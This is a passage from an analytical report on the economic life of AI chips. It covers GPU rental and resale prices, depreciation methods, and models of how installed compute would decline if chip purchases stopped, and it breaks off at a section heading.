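New chips displace old ones first in frontier training, because it needs thousands of chips working in step. More efficient chips let a developer fit a larger training run into the same building, and a slower chip in the group can hold back the rest. Inference doesn't need as many chips at once. Old chips can serve more users by running more copies of the model, so, as Alpine Macro wrote in a client note reported by Ma, "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality".

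In these measurements, Blackwell's advantage is very large when a huge model has to answer quickly, and small or absent when a model fits comfortably on one old GPU. Chung and colleagues found, for example, that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used less energy on an H100 than on a B200, because the model was too small to keep the B200 busy. An owner with both kinds of chip would run the huge model on the B200s and the image generator on the H100s.

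Old chips are also more useful for work that can wait. A GPU uses less energy per request when it handles many requests in one batch, although each request takes longer. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, which is more than the typical gain from replacing an H100 with a B200. An old chip running large batches can therefore use less energy per token than a new one that has to answer immediately. This comparison slightly favors the old chip, since the new one could use large batches too, but it does mean that owners can find work that old chips do cheaply.

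There seems to be plenty of such work. *Depreciation* quotes an estimate from the reporters James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart that inference makes up 80% to 90% of AI's computing. The boom also makes old chips easy to absorb, because each generation has been much smaller than the next. When A100s made way for H100s, they moved into a much larger and growing market for inference.

Those conditions might not last. If demand for inference stopped growing just after companies had installed a very large generation of chips, there might not be enough paying work for all of them. But chips move down this order only because better ones arrive. Without new chips, the best ones installed would remain the best available for whatever frontier work continued.

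### Old chips still at work, and when clouds retire them

Google has the oldest AI chips known to be in heavy use. According to Zeoli, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old, which would date from about 2017 and 2018, were running at full utilization. Zeoli reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, has also described the A100 as fully utilized.

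Burry's objection that a busy chip may not be worth much applies to both statements. Google hasn't published what its old TPUs earn or how many it still has, and a small group of chips is easier to keep fully used. But under the switch-off rule, a chip doesn't have to be worth much to stay on. Google apparently has work for these TPUs that justifies their electricity and space, even though it could install its own newer chips instead. It also writes the software for them, so no supplier can force it to retire them by ending support.

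Companies that rent out GPUs have to consider what customers ask for, and their retirement dates are public. Zeoli lists these:

| Design | Retirement | Age, according to Zeoli |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | Withdrawn by both Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure | About seven years |
| V100 | Withdrawn by Azure in September 2025 | Eight years |
| P100 | Last ones shut down by Google Cloud on September 21, 2026 | Nine years |

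The ages are approximate. Epoch AI dates the P100's launch to 2016, which would make it ten years old, so Zeoli may be counting from when Google first offered it. Many individual GPUs were probably younger than their design, because cloud companies keep installing a chip for some time after its release. A company that bought P100s two years after launch would have had them for about eight years by that date.

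Zeoli writes that none of these designs left service because the chips had stopped working. The dates are therefore evidence about economic life, and they come from a period when much better chips were available and data center power was often scarce. A six-year life looks cautious by comparison. But these fleets were small by current standards, so a little low-paying demand was enough to keep them in use. The millions of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs now installed may not all stay in use for as long.

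A chip can also become obsolete when new software stops supporting it. In August 2025 Nvidia released CUDA 13.0 without support for Volta, the generation that includes the V100, which was then eight years old. Owners could keep running existing programs on an earlier version of CUDA. But new programs and models are increasingly written for recent versions, and an owner who stays on an earlier one has to adapt them or do without them.

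If Nvidia treats Ampere the same way, it will end software support for the A100 in about 2028, a year before CoreWeave's contract for A100 capacity ends. The customer may not mind if it already has the software it needs, but a developer that wanted to use leftover A100s to train a new kind of model would have more trouble. If the chips were worth using, Nvidia or a group of large owners could prevent or reverse this kind of obsolescence relatively cheaply by paying a few engineers to maintain the software.

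### Titan and Bitcoin miners

The switch-off rule is hard to apply to Titan because the machine earned no rent to compare with its costs. Many of its GPUs had failed by the time Oak Ridge shut it down in 2019. Goedecke writes that Titan could still have kept running, but that the laboratory retired it because money and maintenance effort did more good on Summit.

Titan's retirement fits the scarce-power rule if the rule also covers other scarce resources, such as staff hours or an annual budget. An owner should still drop the old machine when a new one produces more income from the same amount of the scarce resource. Here "income" has to mean the value of the research, which nobody can measure exactly. On this reading, Titan is a warning that organizations retire working machines even when nobody has to make a profit from them. But without Summit as a replacement, the laboratory would have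 had to choose between Titan and no machine of that size, which would have given it a much stronger reason to keep repairing Titan.

*Depreciation* cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining machines have an economic life of only 16 months, although many owners depreciate them over five years. If AI chips had equally short lives, even Burry's three years would be too long.

A good estimate of how long Bitcoin machines last depends on using the right test. The analyst Paul Butler tracked how much machines of each age could still produce, and found that recent ones went on producing for about four years. *Depreciation* objects that a machine is obsolete as soon as its Bitcoin no longer pays for its electricity, which happens much earlier. It prefers an estimate by Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll, who compared income with power costs and got about five quarters. Their test is the same as the switch-off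 rule for an owner with spare power, so that rule does work for Bitcoin machines.

The reason is the way Bitcoin pays its miners. The network issues a roughly fixed number of coins each day and shares them out according to computing power:

daily income = (machine's computing power ÷ network's computing power) × coins issued per day × price of a coin

Suppose a mining machine earns $10 a day and uses $4 of electricity. If other miners install enough new machines to triple the network's computing power, the first machine's income falls to $3.33 a day at the same coin price. It now loses money, although it works as well as before. The miners as a group still produce the same number of coins, divided among more machines.

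AI customers have bought more computing as it has become cheaper, so their total spending isn't fixed and a new chip doesn't automatically take an equal amount of income from an old one. Electricity is also a much smaller part of the cost than in Bitcoin mining. At Zeoli's figures, a six-year-old A100 earns about three times its whole operating cost and more than 20 times its electricity bill. An older AI chip can also move to easier work, while a Bitcoin machine can do only one calculation.

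AI could resemble Bitcoin mining if spending on computing stopped growing while companies kept adding chips. More and better hardware would then split the total income, and old chips could soon earn less than they cost to run. This might happen early in a stall, while companies were still receiving chips they had already ordered.

If the new machines stopped coming, though, even the Bitcoin machine would stay useful for longer. Its share of the network would stay the same, and at a steady coin price it would keep earning $10 a day for as long as it worked. Miners who had unplugged older machines but not scrapped them could also switch them back on if the price of Bitcoin rose.

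## What older chips rent and sell for

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, for as little as $1.70 in October 2025, and a year later for about $2.74, though the chip could do the same work throughout. Rents and resale prices are the most direct evidence of how a chip's value changes with age, but people on both sides of the dispute often compare different kinds of prices.

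### H100 and A100 rents

A customer who rents a GPU at short notice pays a spot or on-demand rate, and one who commits to a year or more usually pays less per hour. Most deals are private, so firms that publish price indexes have to collect the figures themselves. SemiAnalysis, for example, surveys neoclouds and their customers (*The Great GPU Shortage*).

Most of the H100 rents in the table come from Zeoli. The March 2026 spot figure is from SemiAnalysis, and the October 2026 figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

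| Date | Kind of rent | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Market peak | More than 8.00 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | 4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 |
| March 2026 | Spot | 2.82 |
| September 14, 2026 | Spot | 2.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Actual neocloud deals | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised, median of 36 listings | 3.53 |

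Comparing the 2023 peak with the $1.70 contract exaggerates the fall in rents, because the peak was a short-notice price during a severe shortage and the contract price was discounted for a year's commitment. Spot rents alone fell by about 22% a year between mid-2024 and September 2026. One-year contract rents rose 38% in the five months to March 2026, while on-demand capacity sold out. Advertised rents in October were 29% above what customers were paying, so comparing a list price from one year with a price paid in another can distort the trend in either direction.

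Amazon's cloud business began renting out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the chip rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli puts the decline at 18% a year. Some of that decline may come from comparing Amazon's list price with a wider market that includes cheaper sellers. If rents kept falling at 18% a year, they would reach the A100's running cost of about $0.40 an hour in five to seven years, when the design would be at least 11 years old. The actual decline has been much less steady, and A100 rents rose in 2026.

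Ornn Compute argues that it is extremely hard to predict how much value a GPU will lose to newer designs. The H100's rental prices support this, since nobody could have predicted their 2026 recovery from the chip's age.

### Rents below a dollar

*When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026), from the investment firm Research Affiliates, reports the lowest figure in the dispute, with H100 rents falling below $1 an hour in early 2026. According to an endnote, this refers to the "open/spot market", and index rates were still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. But SemiAnalysis' spot index stood at $2.82 in March, so the sub-$1 figure can't be a typical spot rent. It may be the cheapest offer on an open marketplace, perhaps for machines that the owner can take back without notice.

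The figure matters because Brightman used rents to estimate how long an H100 is profitable. His formula for one year is:

economic profit = rent × 8,760 hours × 60% − purchase cost ÷ 5 − operating cost − 8% of book value at the start of the year

The last term is the return that investors could expect elsewhere. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%. Brightman concludes that the chip's productive life is closer to three years than five.

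These returns imply a purchase cost of about $33,000. To make $36,000 in its second year, the chip would have had to rent for more than $8.50 an hour. An H100 bought at release was in its second year from late 2023 to late 2024, and spot rents had fallen to $4.77 by the middle of that period. So the estimate seems too high at the start as well as too low at the end. In the fourth year, a rent of $2.35 would turn the $4,400 loss into a profit of about $1,200, even if the owner paid $0.40 an hour in operating costs all year, including when the chip was idle.

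On Brightman's figures, the chip in its fourth year brings in about $3,200 more than it costs to run. It makes a loss only after the purchase cost and the return to investors are counted, and Brightman accepts that the owner would keep it in service. A company that replaced nothing would earn less on its capital, but its computing capacity would shrink only as chips failed or as it switched them off. So a three-year economic life doesn't mean, as Brightman writes, that companies must replace roughly a third of their hardware every year "just to maintain capacity". He also estimates that only about $215 billion of the hyperscalers' $650 billion of investment in 2026 adds to their capital. That estimate measures added value rather than added computing capacity, because the chips it treats as used up can still compute.

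### CoreWeave's renewals

Owners with long contracts never received the 2023 peak rents, so they had less income to lose when rents fell. According to Tom's Hardware, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in November 2025 that a customer had immediately rented a batch of H100s from an expired contract at 95% of the original price. The market rent around then was between $1.70 and $2.10 an hour. If the new customer paid a similar rate, the original contract was for roughly $1.80 to $2.20, about a quarter of the spot peak.

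This probably also explains how Intrator could say in August 2026 that prices for older designs were as high as they were years ago, or higher. The statement is false for spot rents and for Amazon's original A100 price, but it could be true of CoreWeave's contracts. The A100 contract that runs into 2029 is further evidence that some customers will commit to an old chip for years, although CoreWeave has not disclosed the price.

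One batch of chips chosen by a chief executive is a small sample. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that an outsider should check how the two parties to a renewal are connected. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and is one of its competitors, so a price they agree on may depend on more than the chips.

Larger tests will come when contracts end on more than 130,000 of CoreWeave's GPUs in 2027 and on about 170,000 more in 2028. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) reports Intrator's claim that customers are already competing for this capacity. The headline goes further than he did, since customers can compete for capacity without having signed for it. If each counted as one H100, 300,000 GPUs would be only about 2% of the installed stock at the end of 2025.

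### Kshirsagar's three conditions

Nvidia has defended long depreciation schedules partly by pointing to the resale market, in which old chips find new owners and lighter work. Mihir Kshirsagar directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In October 2025, Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, had put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, relying partly on the unnamed Google architect's remark about wear. Two months later he took up Nvidia's defense in CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He called it the industry's best argument, but wrote that it could justify schedules of five or six years only if three things were true:

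1. There are enough buyers to absorb the old chips at meaningful prices.
2. New chips don't arrive faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones.
3. Rents for old chips are high enough to reflect strong demand.

He thought rents were already evidence against the industry's view. On December 17, 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. He concluded that both rents had collapsed to operating cost plus a small margin. But using Zeoli's figure of $0.40 an hour for operating cost, the H100 rented for about five times its operating cost and the A100 for about three times.

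Kshirsagar also asked whether rents cover the cost of buying the chip. Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and is rented out 70% of the time for six years. The owner then needs an average rent of about $1.90 to recover the price and earn a 10% annual return. The $1.70 contracts of October 2025 fell short, the December rent was just above that level, and every 2026 rent in the table is well above it. But the owner needs to average $1.90 over all six years, so one year of higher rents doesn't guarantee the return.

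The H100 has about 3.2 times the A100's peak speed but rented for only 1.6 times as much, so customers were paying twice as much per unit of computing on the A100 as on the H100. That would be unlikely if nobody wanted old chips. He instead took the narrow price gap as another sign of collapse, because he expected a healthy market to price the H100 far above the A100.

Kshirsagar expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to reduce the value of the H100, as Tesla's price cuts on new cars had reduced the value of used ones. Used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year, because few people buy used if new costs the same. Through October 2026, Blackwell had not had this effect. Chip sales grew rapidly, but rents for older chips rose because demand grew even faster. Kshirsagar also assumed a 25-fold efficiency gain for Blackwell, far more than Chung and colleagues measured.

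His doubt about the number of buyers is harder to dismiss. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center products a year when he wrote, and the companies that buy old chips had not grown nearly as fast as those sales. The A100s and early H100s now on their second contracts date from when Nvidia sold far fewer chips. Few owners have tried to sell, either. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. They can only rent the chips out, so the resale market has never had to absorb a large fleet.

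The 2026 rents are therefore an answer to Kshirsagar only for chips bought up to about 2023. The Blackwell cohorts are far larger, and their chips won't need second users in large numbers until the end of the decade.

### Used chips at $60 and $18,500

Resale prices vary even more than rents do. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from second-hand parts, ran it for a year, and collected prices for used GPUs, partly from eBay listings. All the used prices in the table are for GPUs without a server, as of March 2026. The last column compares them with launch prices, except for the H100, where it uses the 2024 list price of roughly $32,000.

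| GPU | Used price | Share of original price |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 gigabytes | $60 | 0.6% |
| A100, 40 gigabytes | $1,900 | 16% |
| A100, 80 gigabytes | $5,800 | Original price not given |
| H100 | $18,500 | About 58% |

Age explains much of the disagreement. The V100 in the table came out almost eight years before these prices were recorded, the A100 almost six and the H100 about three and a half. Memory also matters: an A100 with twice the memory costs three times as much. A small-memory V100 can't hold most current models on its own, so its price is a poor guide to what an H100 will be worth at the same age.

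Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the V100 and A100 prices:

price = launch price × exp(−(t ÷ τ)^β)

Here t is the time since release in months, τ sets how long the decline takes, and a β above 1 means the decline speeds up at first instead of staying at a constant percentage. The fitted values are τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100. At the H100's age of 41 months, the V100 curve gives 51% of the launch price and the A100 curve gives 86%. So a claim that H100s keep nearly 80% of their value is compatible with V100s being priced at $60.

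The figure near 80% is harder to reconcile with the same paper's H100 price. For $18,500 to be 80% of the original price, that price would have to be about $23,000. The figure might instead refer to a complete server, a later month when rents were higher, or asking prices. Nobody can check it without those details.

The curves fit the past closely but are poor forecasts. Extended forward, the A100's curve gives a price of about $280 in March 2027 and $10 in March 2028, more than nine months before CoreWeave's contract ends. At a rent of $1.02 an hour, an A100 would earn back that $10, after operating costs, in about 16 hours.

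A complete system also holds its value better than a bare GPU. Cao and colleagues paid about $200 for each V100 in 2024, and the whole cluster cost $32,000. By March 2026 the price of a V100 had fallen 70%, to $60, but an identical cluster would have cost $22,000, only 31% less. The GPUs' share of the total cost had fallen from about 80% to 35%.

The gap between resale prices and rents supports the same conclusion. At the lowest rent Zeoli gives, a $1,900 A100 would earn back its price in about six months. Few owners would sell so cheaply if the buyer needed only the card. Kshirsagar points out that the buyer also needs a server, a network and space in a building with enough power. Most people who have these already own GPUs, so a bare card can sell for little even when the same chip earns good money in a working data center.

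The prices for old cards are asking prices, and sellers usually ask for more than they get, so actual sale prices may be even lower. The $60 V100 price is for bulk buyers, which lowers it somewhat, but a bulk discount can't account for a fall from $10,000.

Those $60 chips had lost more than 99% of their price and could still serve small models well, but they needed far more electricity than new chips to serve large ones. With software that the team wrote for them, the 128 V100s processed about 224,000 tokens a second on a language model with 8 billion weights, 3.6 times as many as one new B200, which costs about $75,000. That test favored the V100s, and on real chatbot conversations the cluster was about half as fast as the B200. On a model with 70 billion weights, it processed 1,500 tokens a second, compared with 37,000 for eight B200s, and used about 40 times as much electricity per token.

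The GPUs were also reliable, with only one of the 128 (0.8%) failing during the year. One failure is too few to establish a rate, and the team had already rejected weak GPUs after stress tests. Still, the result is useful because there is little other evidence on old, heavily used chips.

### Half the cash in two years

Zeoli uses the H100's rents to argue that both sides of the accounting dispute are looking at the wrong thing. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It runs 6,132 hours a year, which is 70% of the time, and costs $0.40 an hour to run. For the first three years it earns the spot rents of the time, and for the last three Zeoli assumes $2.35:

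(2.35 − 0.40) × 6,132 ≈ $12,000 a year

The total over six years is about $101,000, and half of it comes in the first two years. The table compares this cash with two depreciation methods. Its last column divides the $40,000 in proportion to each year's cash, as a perfect schedule would.

| Year | Cash after operating cost | Straight-line | Sum-of-years-digits | In proportion to cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
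| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $11,400 | $12,900 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $9,500 | $7,000 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $7,600 | $5,800 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,700 | $4,800 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $3,800 | $4,800 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $1,900 | $4,800 |

Under straight-line depreciation, the owner reports a profit of $25,800 on the chip in its first year and $5,300 in its sixth. Zeoli accepts the six-year period because the chip is still earning well at the end of it, but he argues that equal yearly charges put too little of the cost in the early years, when most of the money comes in.

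The example doesn't depend much on his assumption about the last three years. If rents fell by 18% a year after the fourth year, as the A100's did on average, the first two years would provide 54% of the cash instead of half. The chip earned back its price in about 17 months, so even a three-year life would have been profitable for this cohort.

How well straight-line depreciation fits a chip's income depends a great deal on the date of purchase. Nearly all the shortfall in the straight-line charges is in the first year, when the chip earned shortage rents averaging about $5.70 an hour. After that, income is fairly level. Sum-of-years-digits depreciation is only a modest improvement, though Zeoli says it tracks the cash closely. It puts about $5,200 of the $40,000 in the wrong years, compared with $6,600 for straight-line. An owner who rented out an H100 for a year at $1.70 an hour in October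 2025, then renewed at $2.35, would have seen income after operating costs rise by half as the chip aged. An owner who signed a three-year fixed-price contract in 2023 would have had level income, which straight-line charges fit well.

Zeoli notes that lenders already act as if GPUs earn their money early, since they require borrowers to repay GPU loans over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract. That is sensible caution whatever happens to rents later, so it doesn't show that lenders expect the chips to be nearly worthless after five years. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave's lenders accepted six-year straight-line depreciation in the loan terms.

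Zeoli also estimates how the end of growth would affect profits if every cohort earned like the one in the example. Straight-line depreciation would equal 31% of the cash from a fleet growing by 50% a year and 40% of the cash from a fleet that had stopped growing. Owners would therefore lose about nine points of margin when growth ended, even if no chips failed and no rents fell. That could make it harder for them to borrow for new chips.

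### Shortage and glut

Rents rose during 2026 because customers wanted more computing than they could get, not because chips had become more durable. A shortage can double a GPU's rent without making the GPU last longer, and a glut can make a working one almost impossible to sell.

High rents may not mean that customers are making money from the chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the prices of AI tokens fell. He attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage rose sharply, but growth in spending slowed, and an economist at the payments company Ramp told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. The two price trends aren't enough to establish this, because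 a GPU's hourly income is the price per token times the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If better software doubles the output, the price can halve without reducing the income. But if developers are renting GPUs at a loss to win customers, rents could fall quickly once investors stop funding the losses.

The market showed signs of loosening by late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30%, from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic was handing back chips. Brokers also described AI startups that had rented more than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. These reports don't give new rents for the H100 or A100, and a few weeks of discounts could easily reverse.

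Rents would have to fall much further before owners had reason to switch chips off. At an operating cost of $0.40, the H100's rent could drop 85% from its October level, and the cheapest A100's about 60%, before owners lost money by running them. Owners might replace them sooner in a building short of power, if they could get new chips.

Kshirsagar argues that surplus chips from an AI bust would be less useful to newcomers than the surplus fiber-optic cable of the early 2000s, because three-year-old chips could not compete with the current hardware that established companies would be running. He assumes that those companies could keep buying new chips. If they also stopped buying during a stall, their own chips would be three years old as well.

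## How fast installed compute shrinks when buying stops

If every company stopped buying chips for three years, most of the chips already installed could still be in place at the end. How many were left would depend on how long owners keep chips and how old the chips were when buying stopped. Sales have grown so fast that well over half of the capacity in place in late 2026 was probably less than a year old, and a stock that young would shrink slowly at first.

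### The stock equation

For any year:

stock next year = stock this year − failures − retirements + purchases

All four quantities are in H100-equivalents. Failures are broken chips that nobody can return to service. Retirements are working chips that owners remove for good. The stock still includes chips that owners switch off but leave in the rack, because they are in place and able to run. When buying stops, only failures and retirements change the stock.

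Price does not appear in this equation. Falling rents reduce capacity only when they give owners a reason to retire chips, so using the rate of price decline as the rate at which chips leave service gives badly wrong answers. Spot rents for the H100 fell by about 22% a year between mid-2024 and September 2026. If capacity shrank at that rate, 0.78⁵, or 29%, of the stock would be left after five years. If 1% of chips fail each year and owners retire none, 95% is left.

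The average price of compute can fall steeply while the installed stock multiplies. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American AI compute rose from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. Valued at rental prices, it was worth $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025, or about $34,000 and $20,500 per H100-equivalent, a fall of 40%. They hold the rent of each type of chip constant, so the whole fall comes from a shift toward newer chips, which rent for less per unit of computing and so lower the average even if every old chip stays in service.

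Brightman's measure of replacement spending also concerns value. He calculates that if AI hardware has an economic life of two years, more than four fifths of spending on it is replacement. But if owners keep chips for six years and purchases grow by 50% a year, the chips they retire in a year equal only 9% of the chips they buy.

### How old the installed stock is

Epoch AI estimates that installed compute totaled 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, and companies installed 2.7 times as much new capacity that year as in 2024. So about 11 million H100-equivalents arrived in 2025 and about 4 million in 2024, leaving little more than 1 million from earlier years. For 2026, the table assumes that additions grew another 2.5-fold, in line with the trend in quarterly sales.

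| Year installed | Capacity, millions of H100-equivalents | Share of the stock at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 1 | 3% |
| 2024 | 4 | 9% |
| 2025 | 11 | 25% |
| 2026 (projected) | 27 | 62% |

The total comes to about 43 million, or 2.7 times the stock a year earlier. This is close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed in November 2026. According to the same page, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an eighth of all the compute installed worldwide at the end of 2025.

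Korinek and McKelvey offer a partly independent check on these rough figures. They start from the electricity that data centers use instead of chip sales, though the two methods share some data on chips. They find that American compute roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, which would be 11.5 million of the 16 million. Korinek and McKelvey's 10.7 million is close to that, though it measures output over the whole of 2025, when the average stock was smaller than at the end. The two estimates agree well enough to support the rapid growth, which matters more for the age mix than the exact total does.

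Counts of individual chips also show a young fleet. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's disclosure that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. A Blackwell has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so the Blackwells were 43% of these chips but about 65% of their capacity. A100s are now a small share of the fleet. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks clusters with about 461,000 Hoppers and 41,000 A100s.

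Epoch AI's totals include retired chips, but excluding every chip installed before 2024 would reduce the total for the end of 2026 by only about 3%.

### Six cohorts and no new purchases

In a simple example, companies increase their chip purchases by 50% a year for a long time, then stop buying. They retire every chip when it turns six, and none fails before that. If the oldest cohort has 100 chips when buying stops, the next five have 150, 225, 338, 506 and 759, for a total of 2,078.

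A year later, the oldest 100 chips turn six and their owners retire them, shrinking the fleet by only 5%. The next two cohorts to be retired have 150 and 225 chips. The newest cohort, with 37% of all the chips, stays in use until the end of the sixth year, when owners retire it all at once.

The table gives the share of the fleet left for this case and for some others.

| Years since the last purchase | Level purchases, retired at six | 50% growth, retired at six | 2.5-fold growth, retired at six | 50% growth, retired at three | 2.5-fold growth, retired at three |
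|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 79% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 88% | 98% | 47% | 64% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 61% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If purchases grow by a factor of G each year and owners retire chips at age L, the share left after t years is:

share left = (1 − 1 ÷ G^(L − t)) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ G^L)

With level purchases, where G is 1, it is simply (L − t) ÷ L.

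If purchases were growing before buying stopped, installed compute shrinks more slowly at first because the fleet is younger. When buying stops, the average chip is 2.5 years old if purchases were level and 1.4 years old if they grew by 50% a year. With growth, few chips are near retirement because companies bought few six years earlier.

The 50% columns count chips, but capacity is even more concentrated in the newest cohorts because a new chip does more work than an old one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. A company that buys 50% more chips each year, each 1.6 times as powerful as the previous year's, adds 2.4 times as much capacity as it did the year before. Quarterly sales of capacity have grown at a similar rate since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year, so the 2.5-fold columns are a better guide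 to how much computing would be left. In those columns, if chips are retired at six years old, 84% of capacity remains four years after buying stops.

A young fleet also needs very little buying to stay the same size. In the example, companies buy 759 chips in the last year of the boom and retire 100 the next year, so they could cut purchases by 87% and still have as many chips as before. If we measure capacity instead, and it grows 2.5-fold a year, they could cut purchases by 99% and keep the total level for that first year. The purchases needed then rise every year as larger cohorts reach retirement.

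The retirement age affects how fast installed compute shrinks far more than the fleet's earlier growth rate does. If owners retire every chip at three years old, none are left three years after buying stops, however fast the fleet had been growing. But owners choose when to retire a working chip, and they have mostly made that choice while better chips were on sale. The table fixes the retirement age only to show its effect.

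### Smoothing the cliff

Real owners don't retire a whole cohort on one day. They have different jobs for their chips, different power costs and different customers. If a fifth of each cohort goes at each age from four to eight, the average life is still six years, but the cliff disappears. With purchases that had grown by 50% a year, the shares left are:

| Years since the last purchase | All retired at six | Retired gradually from four to eight |
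|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% |
| 2 | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 77% | 73% |
| 4 | 61% | 53% |
| 5 | 37% | 36% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 0% | 7% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

If accelerators are retired gradually, slightly more capacity is lost in the first few years, but some remains in use afterwards. More remains if capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year, with 29% left after six years. At the rates operators have reported so far, failures add little to the decline. A 1% annual failure rate would lower the 60% left after five years in the earlier table to 57%.

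How a boom ends matters more. Growth may well slow before it stops. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions were growing about 6-fold a year in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. If capacity purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, stayed level for two more years and then stopped, 28% of the capacity would be left five years after the last purchase, compared with 60% if they stopped without levelling off first. Less would be left because the hardware would be older on average when purchases stopped.

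That doesn't mean less computing would be left in the slower ending. The two extra years of buying would more than double the capacity installed when purchases ended. Five years later, one full-sized cohort would remain in either case, but in the slower ending it would be two years newer. Percentages are misleading when the stocks differ in size, and anyone planning a large training run would care about the number of chips.

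### Absolute and relative erosion

So far the measure has been absolute erosion, the decline in how much computing the installed chips can do. Relative erosion is their decline compared with the best chips on sale at the time. A fleet can fall far behind new chips while still doing almost as much computing as before.

A formula that combines the two comes from an unlikely place. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, studies how to keep computers running in orbit, where every replacement has to come up by rocket. He treats obsolescence as if it were a second way of failing. If λ is the yearly failure rate and g is the rate at which new hardware improves, then after t years:

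relative capacity = exp(−(λ + g)t)

Turyshev measures improvement in performance per watt, which suits a platform with a fixed power supply or a data center that has used up its grid connection. If hardware efficiency doubles every D years, g is 0.693 ÷ D.

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, gives two inconsistent figures for energy efficiency. The first is that leading chips have become roughly 40% more efficient each year, and the second is that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is only about 29% a year. The table uses both rates and assumes that 1% of chips fail each year and none are retired.

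| Years | Original computing capacity still working | Relative to new chips, improving 29% a year | Relative to new chips, improving 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| 3 | 97% | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 95% | 26% | 18% |

After five years, the old fleet can still do 95% of the work it did when new, but new chips using the same power could do 3.6 to 5.4 times as much as the fleet originally did. The gap is similar for chips bought with the same money. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, so after five years the old fleet could do 24% of the work of new chips that cost as much as it did.

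The relative figure applies when a company is deciding whether to replace its chips, or when a developer fears a rival with newer ones. An estimate of how large a model the old chips could train should instead set g to zero.

Putting g into the stock equation would also count the same progress twice. A fleet of 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are each twice as fast is equivalent to 300 old chips (100 + 200) or 150 new ones (50 + 100). Marking the old chips down to 50 because they are obsolete, while still counting the new ones as 200, gives 250, which understates the fleet by a sixth. H100-equivalents already count a faster chip as more capacity, so an old chip's capacity should not also be reduced because newer chips are faster.

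Obsolescence can shrink the stock only if someone removes working hardware because of it. Turyshev's reference design schedules a complete refresh of the computing hardware about every four years. Across all types of parts, planned replacements outnumber those due to failure or wear by nearly five to one. These are planning assumptions for a platform nobody has built, and they presume a steady supply of better parts. If no better chip came out, g would fall to zero and the operator would lose the main reason for the refresh.

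Better software can make up for some of the absolute loss of computing capacity. The economist Golub, reviewing a model of AI and economic growth called GATE, notes that better hardware improves only newly installed computing, while better software improves the whole stock. If 60% of the capacity were left after five years, software gains of about 11% a year would let it do as much useful work as the full fleet did at the start. Korinek and McKelvey use a much higher estimate, that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by two thirds each year. Software progress might be slower in a stall, particularly if it depends on experiments at ever larger scale.

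### Rice's half-life of seven quarters

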